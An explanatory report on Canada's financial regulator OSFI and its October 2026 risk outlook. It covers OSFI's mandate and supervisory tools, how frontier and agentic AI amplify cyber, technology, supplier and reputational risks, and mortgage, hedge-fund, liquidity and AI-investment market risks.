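# OSFI's October 2026 warning on AI and other risks to Canada's financial system

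## OSFI and how it supervises Canadian banks and insurers

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) is the Canadian federal agency that regulates and supervises banks, insurance companies, trust and loan companies and some private pension plans. Parliament established it in 1987 toıts current role of checking that these institutions are financially sound and manage their risks prudently. Since 2023 it has also checked that they can protect themselves against threats to their integrity and security, such as foreign interference. On October 8, 2026, OSFI (2026) published its Semi-Annual Risk Outlook, which updated its view of the dangers facing the financial system and concentrated on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A risk outlook has less force than many other OSFI documents, and its practical effect comes from the laws, guidelines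 and inspections behind it.

### Whom OSFI regulates, and under what mandate

OSFI oversees more than 400 financial institutions and 1,200 pension plans. The institutions include all banks operating in Canada, the Canadian branches of foreign banks, federal trust and loan companies, life insurers, and property and casualty insurers. OSFI has about 1,300 employees and a budget of about $351 million. Fees, mainly from the institutions and pension plans, cover more than 99% of its costs.

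OSFI is a prudential regulator, so it focuses on whether institutions can pay what they owe. In a briefing binder for a new superintendent, OSFI (2021) described its aim as trying to ensure that regulated entities will "keep their promises", such as a bank's promise to repay a deposit certificate when it falls due or an insurer's promise to pay a claim. How fairly a bank treats its depositors is mostly the responsibility of other bodies.

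Parliament set out OSFI's mandate in section 4 of the *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions Act* (1985). OSFI supervises institutions to determine whether they are in sound financial condition and are complying with the law. If an institution falls short, OSFI must promptly tell its management and board, and either take corrective measures or require the institution to take them. OSFI also promotes sound risk management and monitors system-wide events that could hurt institutions' finances, which is the duty a risk outlook serves most directly.

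The same section requires OSFI to strive to protect depositors, policyholders and creditors while having "due regard" to the need for institutions to compete effectively and take reasonable risks. Parliament also wrote into the Act that boards of directors are responsible for managing institutions and that institutions can fail, so OSFI has no legal duty to prevent every failure.

OSFI is reconsidering how to strike that balance. McIntyre (2026), in *Peter Routledge thinks Canada’s financial system can handle more failure*, reported in November that Superintendent Peter Routledge thought emphasizing stability too much could stifle innovation, and that OSFI was reviewing whether years of added safeguards had held back competition. A month earlier, OSFI was considering new minimum standards for banks in response to AI, according to Chouiekh (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new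 rules for AI risks*. The two positions are compatible, but any new AI requirement will have to be justified to a superintendent who is wary of adding safeguards by habit.

Parliament expanded OSFI's mandate through Bill C-47, a budget law passed on June 22, 2023, according to OSFI's *Statement from the Superintendent on Royal Assent of Bill C-47* (2023). OSFI must now also judge whether each institution's internal rules and practices are adequate to protect it from threats to its integrity or security, including foreign interference, and must have it correct any gaps without delay. OSFI's *Integrity, security, and foreign interference* lists fraud, money laundering and cyber security among these threats and classes them all as prudential risks because they can significantly affect an institution and, through it, the financial system.

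OSFI already had a guideline on cyber risk, dating from July 2022, when the 2023 amendment gave it a separate legal ground for acting. OSFI can now demand that a bank fix inadequate protection against intruders, even if the bank has plenty of capital and steady profits.

### What OSFI leaves to others

The Department of Finance develops the policy behind financial legislation. The Minister of Finance presides over OSFI and approves new institutions and certain corporate transactions, while the Superintendent exercises most supervisory powers independently. The Superintendent serves a seven-year term, and the cabinet can remove them only for cause. According to OSFI, however, the Superintendent needs the Minister's agreement that taking control of an institution serves the public good, and the Minister can also order OSFI to take control for national security reasons.

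*Financial safety net*, published by the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation (CDIC), describes the roles of the other federal bodies. The Bank of Canada sets interest rates, supplies liquidity to the financial system and to individual institutions, and oversees payment service providers and financial market infrastructures. CDIC insures over $800 billion in deposits at more than 80 member institutions and handles the failure of any member. The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada supervises how banks treat their customers. The Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC) oversees the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing.

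A single piece of technology can concern several of these federal bodies. If a bank's AI assistant gives customers wrong information about fees, the matter falls first to the consumer agency. If the same system fails and shuts down the bank's payment services, OSFI will want to know why the bank had no fallback, and the Bank of Canada may have to consider the effect on other payment systems. The federal bodies coordinate such cases through the Financial Institutions Supervisory Committee, which meets at least quarterly.

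The provinces regulate credit unions, caisses populaires (the cooperative banks common in Quebec) and securities markets (Government of Canada, 2012). OSFI's expectations therefore do not bind provincial credit unions. The provinces can also incorporate and regulate their own insurers and trust companies. A software or AI company is not a "financial institution" under the Act, so OSFI influences it mainly through what OSFI expects of the banks and insurers that are its customers.

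### OSFI's instruments, from statutes to letters

Legislation has the most force. Parliament has given the Superintendent powers to enforce the Bank Act, the Insurance Companies Act and the Trust and Loan Companies Act. These include directions of compliance (orders to stop or correct a practice), financial penalties, special audits and the removal of directors or senior officers.

OSFI also issues guidelines that set capital and liquidity requirements, such as Capital Adequacy Requirements for banks and the Minimum Capital Test for property and casualty insurers. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Liquidity is the cash, and the assets it can quickly turn into cash, that a bank uses to meet withdrawals. Unlike OSFI's other guidelines, these contain numbers, and some of the consequences are automatic. For instance, as a bank's capital falls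 towards the minimum, tighter limits apply to what it may pay out to shareholders. OSFI also sets the Domestic Stability Buffer, an extra capital requirement for the largest banks that it can raise or lower as conditions change.

Most other guidelines state principles and leave the method to the institution. OSFI's *Guidelines and regulatory notices* says that guidelines are not laws, but that OSFI expects institutions to follow them and supervisors use them to judge whether an institution manages its risks properly. OSFI usually consults the industry before issuing a guideline, which takes time. For a sudden threat, it can issue a regulatory notice, a temporary document that sets expectations without consultation.

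A bulletin carries even less force, because it describes sound practices under existing guidelines. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from April, states that OSFI "expects" institutions to have governance suited to new technologies, and cites principles in its existing guidelines. But it says only that institutions "can consider" particular measures, such as installing software fixes faster. A bank can achieve the same protection another way without defying OSFI, though if it does nothing, it may well have fallen short of the underlying guideline.

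OSFI uses its risk outlooks to tell institutions and the public which risks concern it and where its supervisors will focus. The outlooks impose no new requirements.

Every year OSFI sends each institution a confidential letter with its assessment of the institution's risks, the problems it has found and the outcomes it expects. These letters have no general legal effect, but for the bank that receives one, the letter is likely to matter more than any public document short of a statute, because it turns broad principles into specific demands and a supervisor follows up on them.

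### The three guidelines behind the AI warnings

OSFI's bulletins on AI rest mainly on three guidelines.

In **B-13, Technology and Cyber Risk Management** (July 2022), OSFI expects institutions to govern their technology properly, know what systems they have, and control changes to software and access to it. They should also find and fix weaknesses promptly, and detect and respond to attacks.

The central point of **B-10, Third-Party Risk Management** (September 2023) is that an institution stays accountable for work it hands to an outside supplier, according to *OSFI Guidelines B 10 and B 13*, a summary by the consultancy Botsford Associates. The institution should manage the risks of each arrangement, including the risk that the supplier can't keep operating through a disruption and, for cloud computing, the risk that the institution can't move its systems elsewhere.

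In **E-21, Operational Risk Management and Resilience** (August 2024), OSFI expects institutions to manage operational risks so that their critical operations continue through a disruption, whether from a cyberattack, a failed supplier or an internal fault. E-21's operational resilience expectations took effect on September 1, 2026, five weeks before the October outlook.

All three guidelines would apply to a bank that buys an AI service to screen payments for fraud. Under B-13, the bank would control which data and systems the service can reach. Under B-10, it would examine the supplier and the contract terms, and under E-21, it would plan how to screen payments when the service is down. A separate guideline, E-23, covers the risk that a model is wrong or misused.

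### What happens when an institution falls short

Failing to meet an OSFI guideline is not in itself illegal and carries no fixed penalty. Under OSFI's *Supervisory Framework*, supervisors raise the concern with the institution and explain the outcome they want. The institution then submits a detailed action plan, and OSFI tracks its progress. If the results are unsatisfactory, OSFI escalates.

OSFI escalates its supervision based on an Overall Risk Rating, which runs from 1 (minimal risk to the institution's viability) to 8 (failure imminent). It assesses four categories: the business model, financial resilience, operational resilience and risk governance. All but the smallest institutions also receive a rating for each category. The overall rating starts from the weakest category rating, not the average, and can be better than the weakest only in exceptional circumstances.

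This rule matters for AI because technology, cyber and supplier risks are part of operational resilience. For example, a bank might score 2 for its finances, 2 for its business model and 3 for governance, but 5 for operational resilience because it cannot patch its systems fast enough. Its overall rating would start at 5, and a bank rated 5 is no longer under normal supervision.

In May 2026, OSFI and CDIC published a revised guide to the responses at each rating level. The table combines the rating scale with the responses that Wealth Professional's *OSFI sharpens escalation playbook for Canadian banks and wealth arms* reported from the guide.

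| Rating | Stage | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, normal | Ordinary supervision |
| 5 | 1, warning | Formal letter to the chief executive and board, a surcharge on OSFI's fees, more requests for information, a recovery plan if none exists |
| 6 | 2, material | Possible extra capital or liquidity buffers, an outside monitor, a wider external audit; OSFI begins preparing to take control in case of rapid decline |
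| 7 | 3, serious | OSFI staff may work on site; the board discusses restructuring, asset sales or finding a buyer |
| 8 | 4, take control | OSFI can take control; CDIC can sell, restructure or recapitalize the institution |

On March 31, 2025, only 20 of OSFI's more than 400 institutions were at stage 1 or higher. The revised guide covers banks and trust and loan companies. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder* on the guide, versions for insurers will follow in spring 2027.

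OSFI tells institutions their ratings privately, and the law forbids inappropriate disclosure. Outsiders therefore cannot look up which banks have weak cyber defences or whether OSFI has ever moved a bank to a higher stage because of its use of AI.

### How OSFI uses a risk outlook

OSFI publishes its Annual Risk Outlook each spring. In its April news release, OSFI (2026) said that it may publish an update in the fall if risks have evolved significantly. But OSFI's *Reports and publications* also lists a fall update for 2025–2026, and The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026) called the October 2026 edition a regular update. The publication of an update is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual has happened, and stronger evidence has to come from its contents.

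The spring outlook for 2026–2027 is also a work plan. In it, OSFI (2026) ranked its top risks and described its response to each. AI appeared in a fourth group of "other risks", along with cyber and technology risk, supplier risk and several others. One annex points to the schedule of planned guidance, and another lists what supervisors of banks, insurers and pension plans plan to examine up to April 2027.

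The plan for technology included cyber tests based on intelligence about real attackers, targeted reviews of institutions' defences, and checks on their readiness for the September resilience deadline. OSFI also announced a fourth round of data collection on suppliers and said it would monitor how insurers were building AI into their core operations. OSFI then repeats the outlook's themes in private annual letters to each institution, along with findings specific to that institution.

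### Frontier, generative and agentic AI

OSFI's recent documents use three terms for AI, and they overlap.

*Frontier AI* refers to how capable a model is. OSFI's April bulletin gave the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find weaknesses in software, link them and produce working attacks at machine speed. A bank's security team could use a frontier model to decide which flaws in its systems to fix first, but criminals could also use one to find those flaws before the bank does.

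*Generative AI* creates content such as text, images or computer code. A bank programmer might ask a generative model to write part of a mobile banking app. OSFI's July bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that such code can be insecure because the model may have learned unsafe patterns from its training data.

*Agentic AI* plans and carries out steps towards a goal with little human direction. An AI agent told to repair a fault in the same app could write the correction, test it and release it to customers without a programmer approving each step. A defective correction would reach customers too, which is why OSFI suggests that institutions require approval for high-risk actions.

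One product can fit all three descriptions. A frontier model that writes code is also generative, and it becomes part of an agent once a bank connects the model to its systems and lets it act.

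## What the October 2026 risk outlook said

In the October outlook, OSFI said that geopolitical uncertainty, economic change and rapid technological advances had intensified risk in the Canadian financial system. The Canadian Press reported that the document focuses on how frontier AI can amplify cyber, technology, reputational and third-party risk (the risk that an outside supplier fails or causes harm). OSFI also said that institutions need to strengthen their governance, controls and testing as AI becomes more capable. Its news release said the outlook describes how risks had evolved since the April edition.

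A supervisor could not score the three causes as risks at a particular bank. In the April outlook, OSFI described geopolitics as a driver of risk that can trigger bad outcomes, and said it was concentrating on the risks that affect Canadian institutions directly. For instance, a trade dispute hurts a bank when exporters lay off workers and some of them stop paying their mortgages. OSFI treats AI in much the same way, as something that affects a bank through other risks.

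### How AI amplifies a risk

When OSFI writes that AI can "amplify" a risk, it means that AI can make a risk already on its list more likely or more costly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank faces a 2% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $50 million, for an expected loss of $1 million a year. If criminals use AI to find flaws faster than the bank can fix them, the chance might rise to 4% and the expected loss to $2 million. If AI also helps them reach more of the bank's network, so that a break-in costs $100 million, the expected loss becomes $4 million. The whole increase is still cyber risk, so OSFI needs no separate category for AI.

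In its July bulletin, OSFI wrote that generative and agentic AI amplify the speed, scale and automation of cyber and operational risks. It also made the stronger claim that they are driving a "structural shift in the risk landscape" and challenging existing ways of managing risk.

If AI only makes familiar risks larger, banks can respond by improving what they already do, such as installing software fixes sooner, and OSFI can rely on its current guidelines. But if an attack can finish before any employee has time to react, speeding up the old procedures may not be enough. OSFI does not seem to have settled on one view. It based its 2026 AI bulletins on existing guidelines, yet the day before the October outlook, Chouiekh reported that OSFI was weighing new minimum standards.

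### The four risks

On **cyber risk**, OSFI had already said in April that attackers were using AI-enabled tools that increase the speed and scale of cyber threats, and it cited reported incidents as evidence of their growing sophistication.

**Technology risk** covers failures in an institution's own systems, whether or not an attack causes them. In April, OSFI expected software vulnerabilities in common and required technology to remain the most persistent and high-impact technology risk. It also said adopting AI creates more points of vulnerability. For example, a bank that connects an AI assistant to its customer records has one more system that can fail or expose data.

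**Third-party risk** grows when a bank uses an outside company's AI, because the bank then depends on that company's security and reliability. OSFI was already concerned in April about how concentrated and complex institutions' suppliers had become.

**Reputational risk** is the danger that customers, investors or lenders stop trusting an institution. It matters to a regulator concerned with solvency because banks fund long-term loans partly with deposits that customers can withdraw quickly. OSFI warned in April that liquidity could deteriorate rapidly if depositors and markets lost confidence, and called liquidity the most acute driver of failure under severe stress. An AI system that exposed the account details of a million customers could therefore cost a bank much more than the repair. Most embarrassing AI failures would do far less damage, since few people would move their savings because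 of something like a rude chatbot.

### What OSFI measured and what it judged

The Canadian Press gave no figure for how much the risk had risen or how much AI had contributed. As reported, "intensified" is OSFI's judgment that the risk has grown, and a bank cannot tell from it whether the chance of a serious attack has risen by a tenth or doubled.

OSFI can be much more exact about other risks than about AI. In its April outlook, OSFI reported that 52% of mortgages would come up for renewal by the end of 2027, but it gave no numbers for AI in the main text. This is partly because a lender has a record of every mortgage and knows when a borrower misses a payment, while a bank that suffers a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used AI.

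OSFI has evidence that outsiders lack, including institutions' reports of significant cyber incidents and data on their suppliers. Its judgment may rest on good private information. OSFI could make that judgment easier to check by publishing, for example, the yearly number of serious incidents and the typical time institutions take to install urgent software fixes.

A rise in risk also doesn't mean that banks have become weaker. In April, OSFI considered institutions adequately capitalized overall. In June, BNN Bloomberg reported that OSFI was lowering the Domestic Stability Buffer, a capital requirement for the largest banks, to 3%. That cut doesn't necessarily conflict with the October warning of intensified risk, because extra capital mainly helps a bank absorb losses and would do little to help it fix its software faster or replace a failed supplier.

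### AI in OSFI's earlier outlooks

Since at least the fall of 2024, OSFI has described AI as worsening other risks. Its update that fall warned that AI can exacerbate existing risks such as cybersecurity breaches and weaknesses at suppliers. The mortgage trade publication MPA covered the update under the headline *OSFI: AI and cybercrime now top risks to Canadian banks*, which went further than OSFI's warning.

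The following spring, in its 2025–2026 outlook, OSFI gave its priority risks the same titles as a year earlier, and none of them was AI. OSFI said AI brought new challenges of governance and complexity, and could amplify fraud and other financial crime.

On October 9, 2025, OSFI (2025) published a fall update that kept the four spring risks and emphasized two more, related to tariffs and housing market strains. OSFI still judged institutions resilient enough to absorb them.

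| Outlook | Risks OSFI emphasized | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2024 | AI, cybercrime, reliance on suppliers and financial crime, according to MPA | Worsens existing risks, including cyber breaches and supplier weaknesses |
| Spring 2025 | Integrity and security, wholesale credit (lending to businesses), funding and liquidity, mortgages | Could amplify fraud and other financial crime |
| Fall 2025 | The same four, plus tariffs and housing market strains | Not among the six emphasized risks |
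| Spring 2026 | Mortgages, non-bank financial institutions, funding and liquidity | One of several "other risks"; amplifies existing risks |
| Fall 2026 | Frontier AI | Amplifies cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks |

The fall updates seem to focus on whatever has changed most since the spring, which in 2025 was trade, so their subject is a poor guide to how OSFI ranks its risks. OSFI could devote the October 2026 outlook to frontier AI and still regard mortgages as the greater danger to Canadian banks. The spring 2027 outlook will be a better guide, because OSFI sets out its priorities for the year in its spring editions.

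OSFI's basic idea that AI amplifies other risks has changed less than its examples of those risks. In spring 2025, the examples were fraud and other financial crime. In April 2026, OSFI planned to assess what AI meant for model, cyber, fraud, money laundering and third-party risks. In October, The Canadian Press listed cyber, third-party, technology and reputational risks, of which only the first two were in the April plan. Fraud's absence from the October list doesn't mean that AI-assisted fraud has become less important, since criminals can use a stolen password to take money as well as data.

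In its discussion of liquidity in the April outlook, OSFI also said that investors' doubts about debt-funded AI spending by large technology companies had contributed to episodes of market volatility. AI could affect a bank's funding through such volatility even if the bank used no AI and no criminal used AI against it.

### What changed between April and October

In the main text of its April outlook, OSFI gave AI one short paragraph and a few mentions elsewhere. That paragraph was mostly about the benefits and added vulnerabilities of institutions' own use of AI. OSFI devoted its October update to frontier AI, which matters even to a bank that doesn't use AI, because criminals can use it.

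OSFI's response changed too. In April, the AI-specific steps it listed were to deepen its own understanding of how the financial sector uses the technology and to keep assessing the effect on other risks. In October, it said that institutions themselves needed to act.

The shift was less sudden than the two outlooks alone suggest. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that in April OSFI also issued its bulletin on frontier AI and emailed bank technology chiefs about Claude Mythos. Its bulletin on generative and agentic AI followed in July. A bank that had read these documents probably learned little about the threat itself from the October outlook, but it did learn that OSFI now considered frontier AI important enough to put first in its public account of risks to the whole financial system.

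### Governance, controls and testing

The call for stronger governance, controls and testing is general, so what it requires depends on how an institution uses AI. If a bank wants an AI agent to update its payment software, for example, good governance would mean that a named executive approves this use and answers for the results, and that the board understands what could go wrong. Controls might require an engineer to approve each change before the agent releases it, and limit which customer data the agent can reach.

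The bank would start testing before the agent touches the real payment system. It could run the agent on a copy, give it misleading instructions and see whether it makes unsafe changes. It would need to repeat the tests when the supplier updates the underlying model, because the update may change how the agent behaves.

The same three words apply to a bank that has no AI agents but faces attackers who use them. Its board would have to decide how quickly to fix serious flaws and pay for the staff to do it. Its controls would limit how far an intruder could move from one system to the next. The bank would then hire security specialists to attempt a break-in, preferably with the kind of AI tools criminals could obtain.

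### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Superintendent Peter Routledge said that resilience is a competitive advantage as AI capabilities advance. According to The Canadian Press, he added that institutions that use AI responsibly and control the cyber, technology and supplier risks will be well placed to succeed. His argument gives banks a commercial reason to do what OSFI wants. OSFI made a similar point in its April outlook, saying that AI can make institutions more efficient and competitive if they implement it responsibly.

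He is probably partly right. A bank that keeps its payments running during an attack may win customers from one that can't. A bank that can reliably stop and reverse an AI agent's mistakes can also give agents more work, and sooner, than a rival that would learn of each mistake from customer complaints.

But resilience costs money now, and its benefits may not appear for years. Customers can compare mortgage rates in minutes but have almost no way to compare how well two banks would survive the failure of a cloud supplier. A bank that spends less on backup systems can therefore offer slightly better rates and look like the stronger competitor until something goes wrong. Some of the damage would then fall on others, such as businesses waiting for payments from the bank's customers. Competition alone will probably produce less resilience than the financial system needs, so OSFI has reason to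 set expectations even if Routledge is right that resilience pays.

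## Trade, housing and market risks

The geopolitical and economic part of the October warning updates the Annual Risk Outlook that OSFI published on April 14, 2026. In that outlook, OSFI ranked mortgages and other real estate lending as the top risk, followed by non-bank financial institutions (NBFIs, such as hedge funds and private credit funds) and then funding and liquidity. Integrity and security had been the top risk a year earlier, but OSFI judged that work by OSFI and institutions had reduced the potential impact of that risk.

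OSFI ranks risks by probability as well as impact, so the top-ranked risk is not necessarily the one that could do a bank the most damage. It expected more mortgage defaults over the next two years, but thought the losses would barely affect capital at the vast majority of lenders. A loss of funding is much less likely, but it can cause a bank to fail within days.

### Mortgage renewals

Canadian borrowers typically repay a mortgage over 25 years or more but fix its terms for five years or less, then renew at whatever rate is available. Among mortgages due for renewal by the end of 2027, OSFI was most concerned about the 1.3 million, or 22% of all mortgages, that were taken out at the very low rates of 2021 and 2022 and had not been renewed since.

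The Bank of Canada's *Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026), published in May, gives an average payment increase of 15% for the last of the five-year, fixed-payment mortgages from the pandemic. For example, a couple who borrowed $500,000 in 2021 at 2%, to repay over 25 years, pay about $2,120 a month and still owe about $419,000 after five years. If they renew at 3.5%, their payment rises 15% to about $2,430. The mortgages in this last group make up about 12% of outstanding mortgages. Another 14% would renew over the same 12 months with no change in payment on average, and by the second half of 2027 nearly everyone facing a large increase will have renewed.

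Most borrowers have coped so far. Lenders had to check that applicants could afford a higher rate than the one in their contract, and the Bank of Canada found that more than 90% of those who renewed in the previous year got a rate below the one used in that test. Average household disposable income also grew by about 16% between 2021 and 2025. The greater danger is a recession, because a couple who can pay another $310 a month while both are working may be unable to after one loses a job. The bank must then set aside money for a possible loss, and it loses money if the home sells for less than the debt.

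In April, OSFI said delinquencies were still rising "across the board", but in May the Bank of Canada said the share of borrowers falling behind had stabilized, with about 1.3% of mortgage holders more than 60 days late on at least one debt. The Bank of Canada used credit bureau records, while OSFI supervises individual lenders, which may explain some of the difference.

They agree more closely on where the stress is. The Bank of Canada found that arrears rose most among people whose mortgage was more than 4.5 times their income, and were worst among those who borrowed in the Toronto area in 2022 and 2023. That Toronto group holds only about 2% of outstanding mortgage balances. If one in ten of them defaulted and lenders lost 30% of each loan, lenders would lose about 0.06% of all outstanding mortgage balances.

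OSFI also singled out variable-rate mortgages with fixed payments. When rates rise, the borrower's monthly payment stays the same but more of it goes to interest, so the debt shrinks more slowly or grows. The borrower then faces a larger payment increase at renewal. These mortgages made up 36% of new and renewed lending in December 2025, close to the 41% peak of March 2022.

Since 2025, OSFI's main restriction on this kind of risk has limited the share of each lender's new uninsured mortgages that can exceed 4.5 times the borrower's income. OSFI decided in January 2026 to keep the limit. It applies only to new loans, so it doesn't help people who borrowed too much in 2022. For those borrowers, OSFI wants lenders to intervene before renewal, use current property values and hold enough reserves against losses. It also planned to review the lenders with the most real estate lending.

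### Condo prices in Toronto and Vancouver

The typical Canadian home had lost about 20% of its value since the 2022 peak, according to the Bank of Canada, and condos in Toronto and Vancouver were under the most pressure. OSFI reported that condo sales there had fallen to levels last seen in the 1990s and that many new units were worth less than buyers had agreed to pay before construction.

For example, a buyer might have agreed in 2022 to pay $800,000 for an unbuilt condo, planning to put down $160,000 and borrow the rest. When the condo is finished, an appraiser values it at $650,000. A bank that lends up to 80% of a home's value will lend only $520,000, so the buyer needs $280,000 in cash. If the buyer can't find it and walks away, the developer has an unsold condo and less money to repay its construction loan, which may come from the same bank. OSFI considered loans for high-rise condo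 construction especially vulnerable.

Falling prices also leave existing owners with fewer options. The Bank of Canada estimated that 4% of borrowers renewing in 2027, and about 9% in the Toronto area, would be unable to refinance. If prices fell another 10%, those shares would rise to 7% and 12%. TD Economics' *Read the Fine Print* explains that borrowers who stay with the same lender can generally renew without a new appraisal or income check. The Bank's estimates are therefore not forecasts of default. But borrowers who cannot refinance lose the chance to replace the loan with one that has lower payments, which matters most to someone who has just lost income.

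### Hedge funds and private lenders

Hedge funds buy government bonds largely with borrowed money. They usually borrow through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which a fund sells bonds for cash and promises to buy them back soon at a set price. A fund might hold $100 million of bonds with $2 million of its own money and $98 million from repo lenders. If the bonds lose 1% of their value, the fund loses half its own money, and its lenders may demand more cash or collateral. The fund then sells bonds to raise the cash, which pushes prices down and triggers demands on other funds with similar positions.

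This can hurt a bank that has lent to the fund by leaving it with collateral that is losing value. A bank that holds government bonds as an emergency reserve may also find them harder to sell when it needs money. OSFI warned that in an extreme case, banks could take losses and tighten credit, adding to the stress elsewhere.

The Bank of Canada reported that hedge funds make over 40% of purchases at Canadian government bond auctions. Repo borrowing by all asset managers has roughly doubled in five years to around $300 billion, and hedge funds accounted for most of the latest year's growth. Governor Tiff Macklem warned that forced selling by these funds could turn a market shock into a systemic event, according to Wealth Professional's *Macklem warns hedge fund leverage could rattle Canada’s bond market*.

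When war began in the Middle East, some global hedge funds quickly cut their borrowing and sold government bonds. Trading was strained for short periods, but the Bank of Canada found that conditions soon returned to normal. By October, funds had unwound part of their repo borrowing against US and euro area government bonds without obvious stress, according to *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026), a Chinese news report on the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) latest stability report. But the IMF thought the remaining leverage could still cause a disorderly sell-off.

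OSFI was also worried about private capital firms, which lend to businesses and invest in them outside public markets. It said Canadian institutions' exposure to these firms and the companies they own had grown into "a material component of the balance sheet". The borrowers' risk is hard to judge because the loans rarely trade and the firms disclose little. Some banks also pay NBFIs to cover part of their loan losses, but the NBFIs may be less able to do so in a recession.

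The Bank of Canada was less worried about private credit. It said such lending to Canadian businesses remained limited and cited research showing that investors' own money typically makes up 65% to 80% of a private credit fund's assets. Those investors would lose money first, so defaults would probably have to be severe before a bank took losses. This is reassuring about ordinary losses but much less so about panic, because markets may turn against any bank suspected of large exposures before anyone knows the actual losses.

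In April, OSFI responded mostly by gathering information. It was collecting data on individual loans and reviewing how institutions rate and manage their NBFI exposures. It also planned to examine how banks fund hedge funds and test for losses on them. It plans to set out new expectations in a guideline on credit risk.

### When funding dries up

A bank might fund a five-year mortgage with money it borrows from investors for three months at a time. Every three months, it has to repay those investors and find new ones. If new investors refuse to lend, perhaps because of a rumour about the bank's losses, the bank must use its cash and sell its liquid assets. Once these run low, it has to borrow on worse terms and cut its lending, and each step can make other investors more nervous. Depositors may also withdraw their money, possibly faster if they let AI agents move their savings.

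OSFI said Canadian banks' dependence on foreign-currency funding exposes them to shocks abroad. The Bank of Canada thought stress in short-term markets such as repo would do the most immediate harm to banks' ability to finance securities and support trading. But neither institution saw signs of trouble at the time. Investors were charging the largest banks historically small premiums over government borrowing costs, and Canadian banks were among the first to sell bonds again after war broke out.

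Because banks can lose funding so quickly, OSFI focused on preparation. It intended to review banks' plans for replacing lost funding and to check whether international banks had allowed for geopolitical shocks. It also wanted banks to be able to report their funding positions at short notice, including money held in other countries. Revised liquidity rules for certain retail deposits took effect on May 1, 2026, and OSFI was preparing a guideline on how banks assess their own liquidity needs.

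### Trade, war and bond yields from April to October

In April, OSFI warned that the coming negotiations over the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement could threaten jobs and therefore mortgages. By May, the damage from US tariffs was narrower than many had feared. The Bank of Canada reported that most Canadian exports to the United States still faced no tariff, although tariffs had hurt the industries they targeted and the agreement's future was uncertain.

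The share of loans that large banks no longer expected to recover in full was still rising slowly for small businesses but falling for large companies. Small-business loans are only about 6% of these banks' lending to Canadian businesses. Smaller banks and credit unions in regions that depend on a tariff-hit industry face more risk, because they can't offset their losses with lending elsewhere.

After US and Israeli forces struck Iran, the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil tankers, caused one of the largest disruptions to energy markets in history, according to the Bank of Canada. Expensive oil both raises inflation and slows growth. A central bank would normally cut interest rates to help a weak economy, but it may have to keep them high to control inflation, leaving borrowers with less relief.

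*Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, an IMF article by Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), reported that the average yield on ten-year government bonds in the Group of Seven countries, which include Canada, rose by more than one percentage point between February and September, reaching its highest level in nearly two decades. The article attributed the rise to oil prices, persistent inflation, heavy government borrowing, strong demand for investment and expectations of faster growth from AI.

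When yields rise, existing bonds lose value. A ten-year bond that pays 3.5% a year is worth about 8% less if the market yield rises from 3.5% to 4.5%. These losses hurt leveraged hedge funds and reduce the value of the collateral behind many loans.

Higher yields also tend to push up fixed mortgage rates. The Bank of Canada based its estimate of a 15% payment increase on the interest rates markets expected on May 19. If the couple in the earlier example renewed at 4.5% instead of 3.5%, their payment would be about $2,650, or 25% more than before renewal. The actual change in rates since May is probably less than one percentage point, since part of the rise in yields came earlier and the Group of Seven average may differ from Canada's. Still, some borrowers who have yet to renew could face larger increases than the May report suggested.

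### How much the banks can absorb

Canada's large banks entered this period in good condition. The Bank of Canada calculated that their highest-quality capital averaged 13.7% of their risk-weighted assets in the first quarter of 2026, about two percentage points more than before the pandemic. The money they had set aside for bad loans, as a share of lending, was about 30% larger than three years earlier.

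The Bank of Canada also tested the large banks against a hypothetical crisis in which oil stays near US$100 a barrel for at least three years and financial markets suffer stress similar to that of 2008–09. Unemployment reaches about 10% and house prices fall by about 25%. The banks lose slightly more than 1% of their loan balances, a higher rate than in the 2008–09 crisis but lower than in the recessions of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Their reserves and part of their earnings cover the losses, so their regulatory capital does not fall.

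The test results are good evidence that the large banks could survive a deep recession and a housing slump together, but weaker evidence about a panic, because the test did not explicitly model many investors trying to raise cash at once. The Bank of Canada acknowledged that this could make the real outcome worse. The banks might also respond to their losses by lending less, which would protect them but hurt businesses and households.

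The IMF's global results were more worrying. In its adverse scenario, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with capital below regulatory limits, up from 18% a year earlier, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). Canadian banks borrow from and trade with foreign banks, so they could be affected even if their own capital held up.

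### The AI investment boom as a market risk

Investors have bid up the shares of companies building AI, and those companies are borrowing heavily to pay for data centres. In May, the Bank of Canada found that information technology made up nearly as large a share of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, as at the peak of the dot-com bubble. Large cloud companies' share of global investment-grade bond sales has risen from less than 1% to 10% since 2024, according to *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks* (Randall, 2026).

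Some of the money returns to the company that invested it. A cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that promises to spend $10 billion on the cloud company's servers. Investors then see a valuable stake and a large future order, but both depend on the developer finding enough paying customers. Vamvakidis and Wu reported that the IMF examined 14 such deals since 2023 and counted about US$300 billion of equity and US$650 billion of debt, in exchange for US$1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. According to Randall, Jason Wu of the IMF described a "triple whammy" if AI earned less than investors expect. The stakes would lose value, the debts would be harder to repay and the promised orders might never arrive.

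The Bank of Canada had given a similar warning in May. It expected companies to fund a growing share of the AI build-out with debt, and said disappointing earnings at even a few of them could cause a sharp repricing of AI-related shares and debt. By then, technology companies accounted for over 18% of the year's investment-grade bond sales in the United States, their highest share in at least 16 years.

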